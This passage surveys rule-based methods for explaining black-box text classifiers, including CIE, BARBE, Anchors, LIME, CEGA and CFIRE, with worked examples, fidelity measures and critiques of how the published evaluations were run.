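For an itemset *A* and a class *c*, Moradi and Samwald print this definition:

Confidence(*A*, *c*) = *P*(*A* | *c*) / *P*(*A*)

Despite its name, this is the formula for lift. Since *P*(*A* | *c*) = *P*(*A*, *c*)/*P*(*c*), the right-hand side equals *P*(*c* | *A*)/*P*(*c*), which is ordinary confidence divided by the base rate. For *refund*, it gives 0.1125/0.05 = 2.25.

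The reported values do not fit this formula, because none exceeds 1. One of the test collections has 50 classes, so an average class contains 2% of the questions and its lift could reach 50. In that collection, the token *mountain* scores 0.666 for the class of questions about mountains. If this were lift, the classifier would assign questions containing *mountain* to that class less often than it does questions in general. An ordinary confidence of 0.666 would result if the classifier assigned two out of three questions containing *mountain* to the class. The reported values are therefore probably ordinary confidences. Anyone reusing the method should check which formula the released code computes.

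The difference affects which rules qualify. With ordinary confidence, the rule {the} → positive from the earlier example would pass a threshold of 0.5, although its lift is slightly below 1. If the classifier assigns one class to 85% of the documents in a collection, most common words would pass a threshold of 0.7 as evidence for that class.

#### Choosing a class for one document

To explain one prediction, CIE finds every confident itemset that occurs in the document and adds up their confidences for each class:

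Score(*d*, *c*) = Σ Confidence(*A*, *c*), over the confident itemsets *A* for *c* that occur in document *d*

The surrogate outputs the class with the highest score. For the question "Where is Mile High Stadium?", *where* adds 0.888 to the score for miscellaneous locations, *stadium* adds 0.666, and the combination of the two words adds another 1.0, for a total of 2.555. The class of counts scores 0.666, all from *mile*. CIE therefore outputs the location class, which matches the black box's prediction.

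In another example, the classifier wrongly assigned the question "What singer's theme song was When the Moon Comes over the Mountain?" to the class for mountains, although it asks for a person. CIE chose the same class because *mountain* scored 0.666 for it, while *when* scored 0.661 for dates. The explanation reproduces the error and suggests a plausible cause, but the scores differ by only 0.005, so one more document could have reversed the result. Moradi and Samwald regard such competing classes as useful information about a model's uncertainty. However, the close scores are the surrogate's, and the classifier itself may have assigned a high probability to its answer.

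Summing also counts some evidence more than once. In the stadium question, *where* and *stadium* contribute separately and then again as a pair. If every combination of four tokens qualifies, they form 15 itemsets, so a class with four related words can easily outscore a class with one very reliable word.

The sum needs a rule for ties and for documents that contain no confident itemset. *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020), a follow-up on medical text, breaks ties by choosing the more frequent class and assigns the most frequent class to documents that no itemset fits. Some of the agreement with the classifier can therefore come from a default that does not explain the classifier's predictions.

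#### The six-part objective for a whole class

A class can have too many confident itemsets for a person to read. To explain a whole class, CIE looks for a subset that does well on six measures:

- **Fidelity** is the share of the documents the classifier put in the class for which CIE names the same class.
- **Size** is the number of itemsets.
- **Number of items** is the total length of the itemsets.
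- **Maximum length** is the length of the longest itemset.
- **Overlap** is the number of pairs of itemsets that share at least one token.
- **Coverage** is the number of documents the classifier put in the class that contain at least one of the itemsets.

An explanation consisting of {refund}, {money, refund} and {good, not}, for example, has a size of 3, 5 items, a maximum length of 2 and an overlap of 1. Lower values are better for size, number of items, maximum length and overlap, so CIE subtracts each of these from its largest possible value. It then maximises the weighted sum

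*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₆*f*₆

where *f*₁ to *f*₆ are the six resulting scores. Cross-validation, which compares settings on different parts of the data, determines the weights. The user sets upper limits on the size, the number of items and the maximum length.

The weights must correct for differences in scale as well as express priorities, because fidelity lies between 0 and 1 while coverage is a number of documents. With equal weights, covering one more document would count as much as raising fidelity from 0 to 1. Both measures use only the documents that the classifier put in the class, so an itemset that often occurs in other classes doesn't score lower on either. Only the confidence threshold can exclude such an itemset.

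Comparing every possible subset would take too long, so CIE uses local search. It starts with the best single itemset, then deletes or exchanges itemsets as long as this improves the total by a minimum factor. It repeats the search on the remaining itemsets and keeps the best result. A local search can miss the highest-scoring subset because it stops when no single change improves the total enough, although Moradi and Samwald write that the procedure guarantees an optimal solution.

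### CIE's results on text classifiers

Moradi and Samwald tested CIE on three text collections. TREC has about 6,000 questions in 50 classes, SST has more than 200,000 phrases from film reviews in five sentiment classes, and the SMS collection has about 5,000 messages classed as spam or not spam. The classifiers were LSTMs, neural networks that read a text one token at a time, so the results do not establish how well CIE would describe a classifier built on a current language model.

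One comparison method, LIME, makes random variants of a document and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for them. Another, MUSE, builds if-then rules from frequent itemsets. The greedy method picks the most important words for each class, and the random method picks words from the class at random. The table gives each method's fidelity for explanations of single predictions.

| Method | TREC | SST | SMS |
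|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| LIME | 0.859 | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| MUSE | 0.754 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| Greedy | 0.744 | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| Random | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.489 |

CIE agreed with the classifier most often on all three collections. MUSE may have been at a disadvantage because Moradi and Samwald adapted it to text themselves and its dependence on frequent words suits text poorly. More seriously, they produced explanations for predictions on the test data and do not describe a separate set for measuring fidelity. If the itemsets came from the same documents, words that occur only once would help CIE reproduce those predictions but not new ones.

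For whole classes, CIE's fidelity fell to 0.887 on TREC, 0.859 on SST and 0.881 on SMS. LIME came close with 50 words per class (0.857, 0.841 and 0.844) but reached only about 0.60 with ten. CIE's advantage was clearer for shorter explanations. On TREC, CIE's global explanation needed 40 itemsets to reach 76% fidelity, while LIME's needed 70 words and MUSE's needed 80 itemsets.

The medical follow-ups replaced words with concepts. *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) used a program that matches phrases to entries in a large medical vocabulary, so that "nsclc" becomes "Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma". Different names for one disease then count as the same item, which gives each itemset more support. But the resulting rules are no longer surface rules, so they cannot show whether the classifier treats the abbreviation and the full name alike.

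On BioText, a collection of passages about diseases and treatments, the method reached a fidelity of 0.917 to BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and 0.908 to an LSTM. Both follow-up papers report these scores and identical figures for LIME and MUSE, even though one describes a test set of 731 passages and the other a split that would leave about 366. The second set of scores is therefore probably not an independent replication. The biomedical study also tested a collection of just over 550 articles on 26 hereditary diseases. The test set was a tenth of these, about 55 articles, or roughly two per disease. Fidelity ranged from 0.889 to 0.921 across three classifiers, but with a test set this small, a single article changes the score by almost 0.02.

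High fidelity required long explanations. In the disease-treatment study, fidelity to BioBERT was 0.698 with ten itemsets per class and 0.890 with 50. BioText has eight classes, so the higher score can involve up to 400 itemsets, far more than a reader can take in at once.

Moradi and Samwald asked 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields to rate explanations from CIE, LIME and MUSE. Each participant received 18 cases from two text collections and two collections of tables. For each case, they saw the classifier's output, the true class and an explanation from one of the three methods. They rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand, how easily they could infer the classifier's behaviour from it, its size, and its relevance to the task. On text, CIE averaged 3.33, LIME 2.74 and MUSE 1.24. CIE scored slightly higher on tables, at 3.49.

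Participants said the confidence figures made it easy to judge the strength of a relationship. The ratings measure plausibility among people who already know the field. Participants did not have to predict the classifier's output on new texts, so the study did not test their belief that they could infer its behaviour.

### Pruning rules and settling conflicts

Even after filtering, a list of rules contains many near-duplicates. Suppose 47 of the 50 reviews with *refund* also contain *the*, and the classifier labels 43 of these negative. The rule {refund, the} → negative has a confidence of 0.91 instead of 0.90, too small a gain to justify a second rule. Analysts can require a longer rule to have a confidence at least some minimum amount higher than that of every shorter rule made from its words. This would remove {refund, the} but keep {good, not}.

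Another approach goes through the rules in order of rank and keeps a rule only if it gives the right class for some document that no earlier rule matches. This produces a short list but can discard an important word. If *refund* and *receipt* always occur in the same reviews, only the higher-ranked word is kept, though the classifier may respond to the other.

The remaining rules can still disagree. Four rules match the review "Not good at first, but a delightful assistant arranged my refund." With the counts used so far, {delightful} → positive has a confidence of 1.00, {refund} → negative and {good, not} → negative each have 0.90, and {good} → positive has 0.70. The surrogate's output depends on how the analyst combines these rules.

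| Method | Class named | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First matching rule, ranked by confidence | positive | {delightful} has 1.00 |
| First matching rule, ranked by lift | negative | {refund} and {good, not} have 2.25 |
| Sum of confidences | negative | 1.80 against 1.70 |
| Sum of confidences without {good, not} | positive | 1.70 against 0.90 |

Using the first matching rule, as Liu and colleagues did in 1998, gives a single reason for each output. But the thirtieth rule applies only if none of the first 29 match, so a reader has to know all of them to tell when it applies. Ranking rules by confidence does handle exceptions well, since {good, not} comes before {good}.

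Summing the confidences of all matching rules lets several moderate rules outweigh a strong one. A linear classifier adds up weights in a similar way, but confidences are poor weights because each is computed without accounting for overlap with other rules. A summed output also can't be explained by a single rule. In the third row, for example, removing either negative rule would reverse the result.

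An optimised subset has fewer conflicts, but it still needs a way to settle the rest, and CIE uses sums for this. CIE's overlap measure does not prevent conflicts, because it counts only itemsets within one class that share a token. For example, {delightful} and {refund} both fit the review above, although they belong to different classes and share no token. For the global explanations in their biomedical study, Moradi and Samwald reduced conflicts by choosing itemsets that covered as many texts as possible while limiting the number of texts covered by itemsets for different classes. Such a selection makes a rule set easier to read, but it can also remove rules that show where the classifier's behaviour varies. This is why, in the original CIE paper, they had criticised earlier rule methods for filtering out overlaps.

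## Rules for a single document, and rules combined from many

Counting over a collection cannot explain a single prediction. Counting within one document does not help either, because every word occurs with the predicted class exactly once, so every possible rule has a confidence of 1. To get useful counts, an analyst can make many variants of the document by deleting words at random, run the classifier on each, and mine rules from the results.

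### Counting over artificial neighbours

The classifier labels the review "Dull it is not" negative, but the counts in the opening example could not show whether *dull* or *not* mattered. Suppose the classifier labels a text negative whenever it contains *dull*. Tossing a coin for each of the four words, and deleting the word on tails, gives 16 equally likely variants, from the full review to an empty text. Eight contain *dull*, and the classifier labels all eight negative. Eight contain *not*, but the classifier labels only the four that also contain *dull* negative. The rule {dull} → negative therefore has a confidence of 1.00, while {not} → negative has a confidence of 0.50, the same as the base rate.

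Deletion can separate words that always occur together in real text, so it can also test whether a classifier relies on a word. But the resulting counts don't describe real text. The support of 0.50 for *dull* comes from the coin flips, not from how often reviewers use the word, and its confidence of 1.00 may not hold in any other review.

Many variants are also texts that nobody would write. *Using Associative Classifiers as a Surrogate for Explainability in Text Categorization* (Anik, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about an air-conditioned theater that describes an "air theater" once the words "too" and "conditioned" are removed. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews may treat such texts differently from real sentences.

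LIME, one of the methods compared with Confident Itemsets Explanation, also makes its variants by deleting random words. It fits a linear model to the classifier's probabilities, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the words' importance scores. Anik objects that 13% to 15% of LIME's variants are empty, though this is mainly a problem for short texts. According to Lopardo and Garreau's *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), LIME randomly chooses how many of a text's different words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. One variant in eight is then empty for a text with eight different words, but only one in 200 for a text with 200.

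### How BARBE finds rules for one prediction

Motallebi, Anik and Zaïane, in *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using BARBE*, combine deletion with association rules. For a text, BARBE works as follows:

1. Make variants of the document by deleting words at random, but never all of them.
2. Ask the classifier for the class of each variant.
3. Treat each variant as a set of tokens and learn rules that connect these tokens with the classes.
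4. Select the rules that fit the original document, and note which of them give the class that the classifier predicted for it.
5. Rank the words. The authors found that the best score for a word was the total support of the selected rules that contain it and give the predicted class.

BARBE needs only the predicted class, whereas LIME needs a probability. BARBE therefore works with more classifiers, but it discards information. For example, a classifier may label nearly every variant of a long review full of complaints as negative. The classes then reveal little, although the probabilities might still show which deletions had an effect.

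The rule learner, SigDirect, searches level by level like Apriori but uses Fisher's exact test instead of minimum support and confidence. For an antecedent *A* and a class *c*, it computes the probability of at least *n*(*A*, *c*) co-occurrences if the two were independent:

*p* = Σ C(*n*(*A*), *k*) · C(*N* − *n*(*A*), *n*(*c*) − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*(*c*)), for *k* from *n*(*A*, *c*) upwards

Here *N* is the number of variants and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Because the exact sum is slow to compute, SigDirect first calculates a simple lower bound and drops the rule if that bound exceeds the significance threshold. It keeps a longer rule only if no shorter rule made from its words has a lower *p*. A final pruning step removes weaker rules.

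A method without support and confidence thresholds suits local explanations, because every document needs its own set of rules and there are usually no correct explanations to tune the thresholds on. However, the analyst chooses the number of variants, *N*, and with enough variants even a slight association becomes significant.

BARBE's method of deleting words can create such associations. It first draws the number of words to delete, from zero to one fewer than the length of the text, and then picks the words. If each number is equally likely, a variant that keeps one word tends to be long and so tends to keep the others too. Suppose a classifier labels an eight-word sentence negative whenever one particular word is present. That word survives in 56% of all variants, but in 67% of the variants that keep some other given word. A rule that predicts the negative label from that other word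 would have a confidence of 0.67 against a base rate of 0.56, even though the word has no effect on the classifier. With 5,000 variants, the rule's chi-square statistic would be about 283, far above the threshold for significance. SigDirect's pruning may remove some of these rules, but its significance test will not. Deleting each word by an independent coin toss avoids the problem.

### BARBE on text

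Anik gives a worked example for a support vector machine (a classifier that learns a boundary between classes) trained on film reviews. The classifier labels the sentence "A movie where tensions build and conflicts arise" negative, and BARBE returns five rules.

| Rule | Support (%) | Confidence (%) | Logarithm of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| {tensions} → negative | 48.91 | 100.00 | −53.82 |
| {conflicts} → negative | 43.56 | 100.00 | −56.92 |
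| {movie} → negative | 50.81 | 99.35 | −52.87 |
| {arise, conflicts} → negative | 25.36 | 98.19 | −56.45 |
| {build} → positive | 2.00 | 31.01 | −55.92 |

These figures contradict one another. If every variant with *conflicts* is negative, every variant with both *conflicts* and *arise* must be negative too, so the pair cannot have a confidence below 100%. The pair also has a higher *p* than *conflicts* alone, which should have excluded it. Random deletion should leave *build* in about half the variants, but the figures for its rule imply that it appears in no more than about 6%.

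The ranking of the words depends on the scoring method. Adding up support puts *conflicts* first with 68.9, followed by *movie* with 50.8 and *tensions* with 48.9. For the same sentence, Motallebi and colleagues count how often each word occurs in the rules and weight the count by confidence, which puts *tensions* (1.00) just ahead of *movie* (0.99).

They criticise LIME for giving *movie* the highest weight in this sentence because, they argue, the word cannot justify a negative label. But BARBE's own rule for *movie* has almost no exceptions, and the classifier may well have learned to treat the word as negative. Their objection concerns plausibility, not faithfulness. The difference matters, Anik explains, because a model might learn from features that accidentally reveal the correct labels. A faithful explanation would name those features, and a human judge would reject it.

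The paper's only evidence on text is two example sentences, without scores. The thesis adds examples from news articles and cyberbullying detection, and compares BARBE with LIME using human annotations, which measure only plausibility.

SigDirect also needs too much memory and time when a text has many different words, so Anik uses it only for short sentences. For longer texts, BARBE uses CFAR, which trains 100 rule learners on subsets of 30 features each and favours the rules that many of them find. This disadvantages combinations of words, although finding them is a main reason for using association rules. If the subsets are random and a review has 300 different words, each word is in about ten of the 100 subsets, but any given pair appears together in only about one.

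### BARBE on tables

BARBE's scores come from tabular data. Motallebi and colleagues trained decision trees at most five levels deep on 11 datasets, then had BARBE, LIME and Anchors explain the trees as black boxes. A tree's path for a case shows which features it used, so they could check each explanation against those features.

The main score, F0.5, combines precision and recall, giving more weight to precision. Precision is the share of features named in the explanation that the tree used, and recall is the share of features used by the tree that the explanation named. A second score, rank-biased overlap, compares the order of the features.

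| | BARBE | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F0.5 | 0.662 | 0.559 | 0.515 |
| Datasets with the highest F0.5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rank overlap | 0.455 | 0.476 | 0.406 |
| Datasets with the highest rank overlap | 6 | 1 | 4 |

BARBE was better at identifying the right features, but not clearly better at ranking them, since LIME had the highest mean overlap. LIME ranks every feature, which raises its recall but lowers its precision, and F0.5 gives more weight to precision. Motallebi and colleagues also treated the methods differently. They left out LIME explanations whose linear model fitted the case badly, but kept all the Anchors explanations because they could not tell which ones were unfaithful. Using a decision tree as the model to be explained also favours a rule learner, because the tree makes its predictions by if-then rules.

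In a separate test on 100 handwritten digits, they changed the values of the features that BARBE ranked highest for a neural network. The network's accuracy fell steadily as the changes grew. They do not report the effect of changing other features by the same amount, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to BARBE's ranking.

### Anchors

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who had earlier created LIME, introduced Anchors in 2018. It explains a prediction with one small set of words, the anchor, that is usually enough to keep the prediction the same. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analyse the method mathematically for text. They define the precision of an anchor *A* for a document *d* as

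precision(*A*) = *P*( *f*(*x*) = *f*(*d*) | *x* keeps every word in *A* )

where *x* is a random variant of *d*. This is the confidence of the rule *A* → *f*(*d*) among the variants. The coverage of an anchor is the share of documents in the collection that contain it.

Anchors looks for the anchor with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 by default. Coverage can be slow to compute, and often no collection of documents is available to compute it on, so the standard software looks for the shortest such anchor instead.

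In one example, a restaurant review praises the menu, calls the service "not bad" and finds the prices fine. The classifier labels it positive, and the anchor is {bad, fine, great, not}, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. Precision is measured on variants of this review and coverage on real reviews, so the classifier may not label 97% of real reviews with these words positive. For example, "Bad food, service not great, prices fine" contains all four words but is a negative review.

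To estimate precision, the software keeps the anchor's words and gives each other word a 50% chance of being replaced with a placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues study classifiers that use TF-IDF, which represents a document by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The placeholder isn't in these classifiers' vocabulary, so replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it. Neural language models process the placeholder, so the proofs don't automatically apply to them.

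#### When an ignored word stays out of the anchor

Suppose a classifier ignores the word *table*. The anchors {good} and {good, table} then have the same precision, and Anchors should select {good} because it is shorter. Lopardo and colleagues use this argument to prove that an ignored word never appears in the anchor, provided the search compares all possible anchors and uses their exact precision.

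The standard software meets neither condition. It examines only promising candidates and estimates their precision from samples, so the estimate for {good, table} may reach 0.95 by luck when the estimate for {good} does not. The authors acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold in this case. A reader who finds an unexpected word in an anchor therefore cannot be sure that the classifier uses it.

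More samples reduce the risk. For a document of *b* words and *n* variants per anchor, the authors prove that all the estimates lie within δ of the true precision with a probability of at least

1 − 2^(*b*+1) · e^(−2*n*δ²)

They also prove that small errors do not change the chosen anchor if it has a clear lead over the other candidates and the threshold is adjusted slightly. With the default settings, the errors must be below 0.0125. By this bound, a 20-word document would need about 56,000 variants for each of its roughly one million possible anchors to reach this accuracy with 95% probability. The bound is conservative, but it shows that a practical search is far from meeting the conditions of the proof.

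#### How a necessary word can disappear

An anchor can also omit a word that the prediction depends on. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both *very* and *good*. For "Food is very good!", Anchors returns {good, very}. If the review has *very* four times, random deletion removes all four from 1/16 of the variants on average, so the precision of {good} alone is 0.9375, just below the threshold. With a fifth *very*, that precision rises to 0.969, and Anchors returns {good} because the variants nearly always contain *very* anyway.

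Lopardo and colleagues proved this for any classifier that requires a set of words, and found the same behaviour in the standard software. LIME is not affected because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

#### Linear classifiers and neural networks

The theory is more reassuring for linear classifiers. Under some conditions, Anchors adds the words with the highest positive influence until the precision is high enough, where a word's influence is its coefficient multiplied by the weight TF-IDF gives it for rarity. This result is approximate, and the approximation improves as documents get longer.

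Lopardo and colleagues tested this on positive predictions by logistic models, which are linear classifiers that output a probability. For each anchor, they took as many words from the top of the influence ranking as the anchor contained. They then computed the Jaccard similarity between the two lists, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists.

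| Predictions | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The match is much worse when the classifier is confident. Many different anchors then keep the prediction unchanged, and the software picks one more or less at random. Running Anchors twice on such a review with the same classifier may therefore give different words.

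Feed-forward neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers, showed a similar pattern. For these networks, a word's influence was estimated from how much the output responds to a small change in the word's value. The similarity was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive predictions, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for those with a probability below 0.75. These networks also used TF-IDF, which discards word order.

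### Why LIME and Anchors name different words

LIME and Anchors both explain a prediction by highlighting words in the document, but Lopardo and Garreau show that they can highlight different sets of words even when the classifier is a simple rule. One of their classifiers labels a review positive if it contains *good*, or if it contains both *not* and *bad*. For a review with all three words, LIME gives *good* the highest weight and gives *not* and *bad* smaller, equal weights. Anchors returns only {good}. It returns the same anchor for a classifier that checks only for *good*, so a reader cannot use the anchor to tell the two classifiers apart.

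Neither explanation is wrong by its own standard, since Anchors searches for words that are enough to keep the prediction, while LIME estimates how much each word contributes. In another example, a logistic model has coefficients of 5 for *good* and −1 for *love*. LIME reports both words, but Anchors reports only *good*, so a reader of the anchor would not learn that *love* counted against the prediction.

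The difference also showed in a test on logistic models, where the true contribution of each word is known. The Jaccard similarity between the anchors and the words that contributed most was 0.67 for restaurant reviews, 0.29 for Yelp and 0.22 for IMDB. Lopardo and Garreau report that LIME did better. However, the test measures how well a method finds the largest contributions, which is LIME's aim more than that of Anchors. On the long IMDB reviews, LIME took less than a second on average, compared with 34 seconds for Anchors.

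### Merging local explanations into global rules

An analyst can also explain many documents one by one and look for patterns that recur. *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) describes a method called CEGA, which turns each local explanation into an itemset of the important features and the class they support. It then mines these itemsets with Apriori.

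Support then counts only the reviews in which a local explainer marks the word as important. In the earlier example, the classifier labelled 45 reviews containing *refund* as negative. If the explainer marks *refund* as important in only ten of them, its support falls from 45 to ten. Common words such as *the* drop out if the explainer seldom marks them. The global rules therefore depend on how good the local explanations are, and a systematic error in those explanations will look like a regular pattern.

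CEGA can produce rules in the usual direction, from conditions to a class, or in reverse. The confidence of a reversed rule, which Alkhatib and colleagues call characteristic, is the share of the class's itemsets that contain the conditions. For a dataset of loan applicants, CEGA returned the rule good → purpose = used car, with a confidence of 0.993. This means that the explainer almost always scored buying a used car as favourable. It does not mean that nearly all applicants with good credit wanted a used car, because CEGA also adds this item when an applicant did not want one and the explainer scored that as unfavourable.

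Alkhatib and colleagues tested CEGA on 20 tabular datasets, using separate cases to train the classifier, make the rules and measure fidelity. On the Adult income dataset, CEGA's seven rules matched the classifier's predictions on 88% of test cases. Anchors reached 91% with 378 rules, and GLocalX, a method that merges similar local rules, reached 85% with 23. Across all the datasets, CEGA used far fewer rules than Anchors, and their fidelity did not differ significantly.

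They also report that characteristic rules gave higher fidelity than rules in the usual direction. But they tuned the confidence threshold for the characteristic rules and fixed it at 100% for the others, so the direction may not account for the whole difference.

CEGA handles only two classes, and its public code allows at most three conditions per rule. *CFIRE* removes both limits. It mines only closed itemsets, which are sets of features that would appear in fewer explanations if any feature were added. In a small example from the paper, this reduces 19 frequent itemsets to seven without losing information. For each closed itemset, CFIRE finds the narrowest ranges of values that include the cases whose explanations contain it. If those ranges also include too many cases from other classes, CFIRE divides them with a small decision tree. It then selects a few of the rules that together cover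 the class.

The tests used 14 tabular datasets and 50 neural networks for each, because equally accurate networks can make the same prediction for different reasons. CFIRE ran with three local explainers and kept the rules that agreed best with the network on the cases used to make them. With the same number of rules, CFIRE did better on average than Anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets. With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors did better than CFIRE on eight datasets, using up to three times as many rules.

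CFIRE builds the rules for each class separately, so rules for different classes can overlap. On data about blood donors, one rule predicts "no donation" if Amount is above 250 and at most 4,250. Another predicts "donation" if Amount is above 1,250 and at most 8,500 and Recency is above 1 and at most 4. Both rules apply to a person with an Amount of 2,000 and a Recency of 3. CFIRE resolves such conflicts by using the rule with the highest accuracy, but the reader still sees two contradictory explanations.

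Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, measured how often rules conflict. On the HELOC credit dataset, rules for both classes applied to 79% of test cases with one explainer, even though the final predictions were close to the network's. To reduce conflicts, they count how often each rule decides a prediction and remove the rules that do so least often, as long as accuracy on the cases used to make the rules stays within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the number of rules fell by 31% to 45% on average, depending on the explainer, and the share of cases with conflicting rules fell by 32% to 47%. Fidelity on new cases hardly changed. On one artificial dataset, however, conflicts still affected 30% to 50% of cases.

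None of these tests of CEGA and CFIRE used text documents, and Alkhatib and colleagues list text as future work. The closest dataset is Spambase, a table that describes emails by 57 numbers, mostly the frequencies of selected words and characters. Before pruning, 7% of these emails matched CFIRE's rules for both spam and non-spam when it used LIME, but 49% did when it used KernelSHAP, which also fits a linear model to variants. The choice of local explainer can therefore greatly affect how often the rules conflict, even with 57 features. Ordinary text has thousands of different words, most of them rare, so the same set of important words will recur in far fewer explanations.

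## Testing how well rules reproduce the classifier's outputs

A set of rules with a default class gives an output for every document, so an analyst can measure its fidelity, the share of documents on which it agrees with the classifier. For *N* documents *x*₁ to *x*_N, a classifier *f* and a surrogate *g*, it is

fidelity = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[ *g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. True labels do not appear in the formula.

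### What a fidelity of 87% can hide

Suppose a classifier labels 400 of 1,000 reviews negative. An analyst has several rules for the negative class, and the surrogate labels a review positive when none of them matches.

| | Classifier: negative | Classifier: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule matches | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| No rule matches (default: positive) | 115 | 585 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

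The outputs agree on 285 + 585 = 870 reviews, so fidelity is 87%. The precision of the rules is 285/300, or 95%, and their coverage is 30%. A surrogate with no rules, which always outputs "positive", would have a fidelity of 60%.

Precision alone is misleading because it leaves out the 700 reviews that no rule matches. A single rule that matches 20 reviews, 19 of them labelled negative, also has a precision of 95%, but with the same default its fidelity is only 61.8%. High coverage is also easy to get. In the earlier example, the rule {the} → negative would cover 950 of 1,000 reviews, but its fidelity would be 42%, well below always guessing "positive".

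Fidelity counts agreements that come from the default as well as those that come from the rules. Of the 870 agreements, 585 come from the default, so for two thirds of them the surrogate gives no word as a reason. If the classifier had labelled only 130 reviews negative, a surrogate with no rules would also have reached 87% fidelity. For the same reason, the fidelity of 0.910 that Moradi and Samwald report for Confident Itemsets Explanation on text messages is hard to judge without knowing what share of the messages the classifier labelled "not spam".

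An F-score for the negative class avoids this problem because it leaves out the documents that both models label positive. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall here is the share of the reviews labeled negative by the classifier that the rules also label negative (285/400, or 0.71). Precision is 0.95, so the F-score is 0.81. With several classes, researchers often report the macro F-score, the average of the F-scores for the individual classes.

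### Which documents and how many rules

A fidelity score also depends on the documents used to measure it. Rules about words that occur in only one document can reproduce the predictions used to make them but not predictions for new documents. The analyst therefore needs to test the rules on documents that were not used to mine them, set thresholds or choose between rule sets. These documents should also be new to the classifier, since it tends to make fewer errors on its own training documents. With 1,000 test documents, the 95% confidence interval for a fidelity of 87% runs from about 85% to 89%.

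Precision and fidelity also depend on how often the classifier predicts each class. Suppose the rules still match 71% of the reviews that the classifier labels negative and 2.5% of those it labels positive, but in a new collection the classifier labels 80% of reviews negative. The rules' precision rises to 99%, while their fidelity falls to about 76%, below the 80% achieved by always guessing "negative".

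Adding rules usually raises fidelity but makes the surrogate harder to read. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe this trade-off and show that a surrogate can more easily be both faithful and readable when it has to cover fewer inputs. For example, an analyst who leaves out the 700 unmatched reviews can report 95% fidelity with the same rules. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of rules and which documents it covers.

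### Agreement on the classifier's errors

Suppose the classifier is right about 900 of the 1,000 reviews. A surrogate that always gave the true label would have a fidelity of 90%, higher than the rules' 87%, although it would reproduce none of the classifier's 100 errors. Any surrogate that describes the task well will match an accurate classifier on most reviews.

The overall score does not show how often the rules match the classifier on those errors. Fidelity would be 87% if they matched none of the 100 errors and 870 of the other 900 predictions, or all 100 errors and 770 of the others. Agreement on errors, which the J-Miner test measured, is harder to achieve because knowledge of the task does not help. Measuring it requires true labels, and an accurate classifier leaves few errors to test on. With 100 errors, the estimate can be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

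### Rules for a newsgroup classifier

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, explained a neural network that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics. Their method looks inside the network, so it does not treat it as a black box:

1. For each word in a post, compute the gradient, which shows how a small increase in the word's TF-IDF value would change the score of the predicted class. Multiply the gradient by the word's value and keep only the sign. A 1 means that the word raises the score, a −1 means that it lowers it, and a 0 almost always means that the word is absent.
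2. Keep 1,000 of the 30,346 words. The main version chooses those whose signs have the highest mutual information with the class labels.
3. Learn rules for one topic at a time with RIPPER, a program that adds conditions to a rule and then removes those that do not help on a separate part of the data.

The rules reproduced the network's predictions with a macro F-score of 0.80. A second version, which chose the words by the size of their gradients, reached 0.79.

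| Topic | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Electronics | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Cryptography | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

When the rules match a post, they rarely disagree with the network, but for an average topic they miss almost a third of the posts the network assigns to it. For electronics, 15 rules matched 298 of 1,579 posts, and the network had put 264 of those in the topic, out of 411 it put there in total. This gives an F-score of 0.75. Plain fidelity, the share of all posts on which the rules and the network agree, would be 88.5%, but always answering "not electronics" would score 74% on that measure.

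Some of the electronics rules are also hard to read. One has nine conditions, eight of which require a word such as *key* or *medication* to be absent. Sushil and colleagues interpret this as the network identifying electronics by ruling out the other topics.

The score of 0.80 probably overstates how well the rules would match the network on new posts. The numbers of matching posts add up to the size of the test set and reproduce the published precision and recall, so Sushil and colleagues apparently measured fidelity on the same posts from which they learned the rules. They also ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and many settings, and the scores had standard deviations of about 10% to 18% between runs. They kept the best result for each topic because they wanted the closest description of the network, not rules that would transfer to other tasks.

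The signs also give the rules information that the words alone don't. If a post mentions a *circuit* but the network labels it "medicine", the word probably lowers the score for medicine and gets a −1. The rule {circuit = 1} → electronics then doesn't match the post, so it avoids an error that a rule about the word itself would make. The rule had no exceptions in 32 posts, but the network may still give other labels to some posts that contain *circuit*. A reader also can't apply the rule to a new post without running the network first. Sushil and colleagues acknowledge that their transformed inputs already encode some information about the network.

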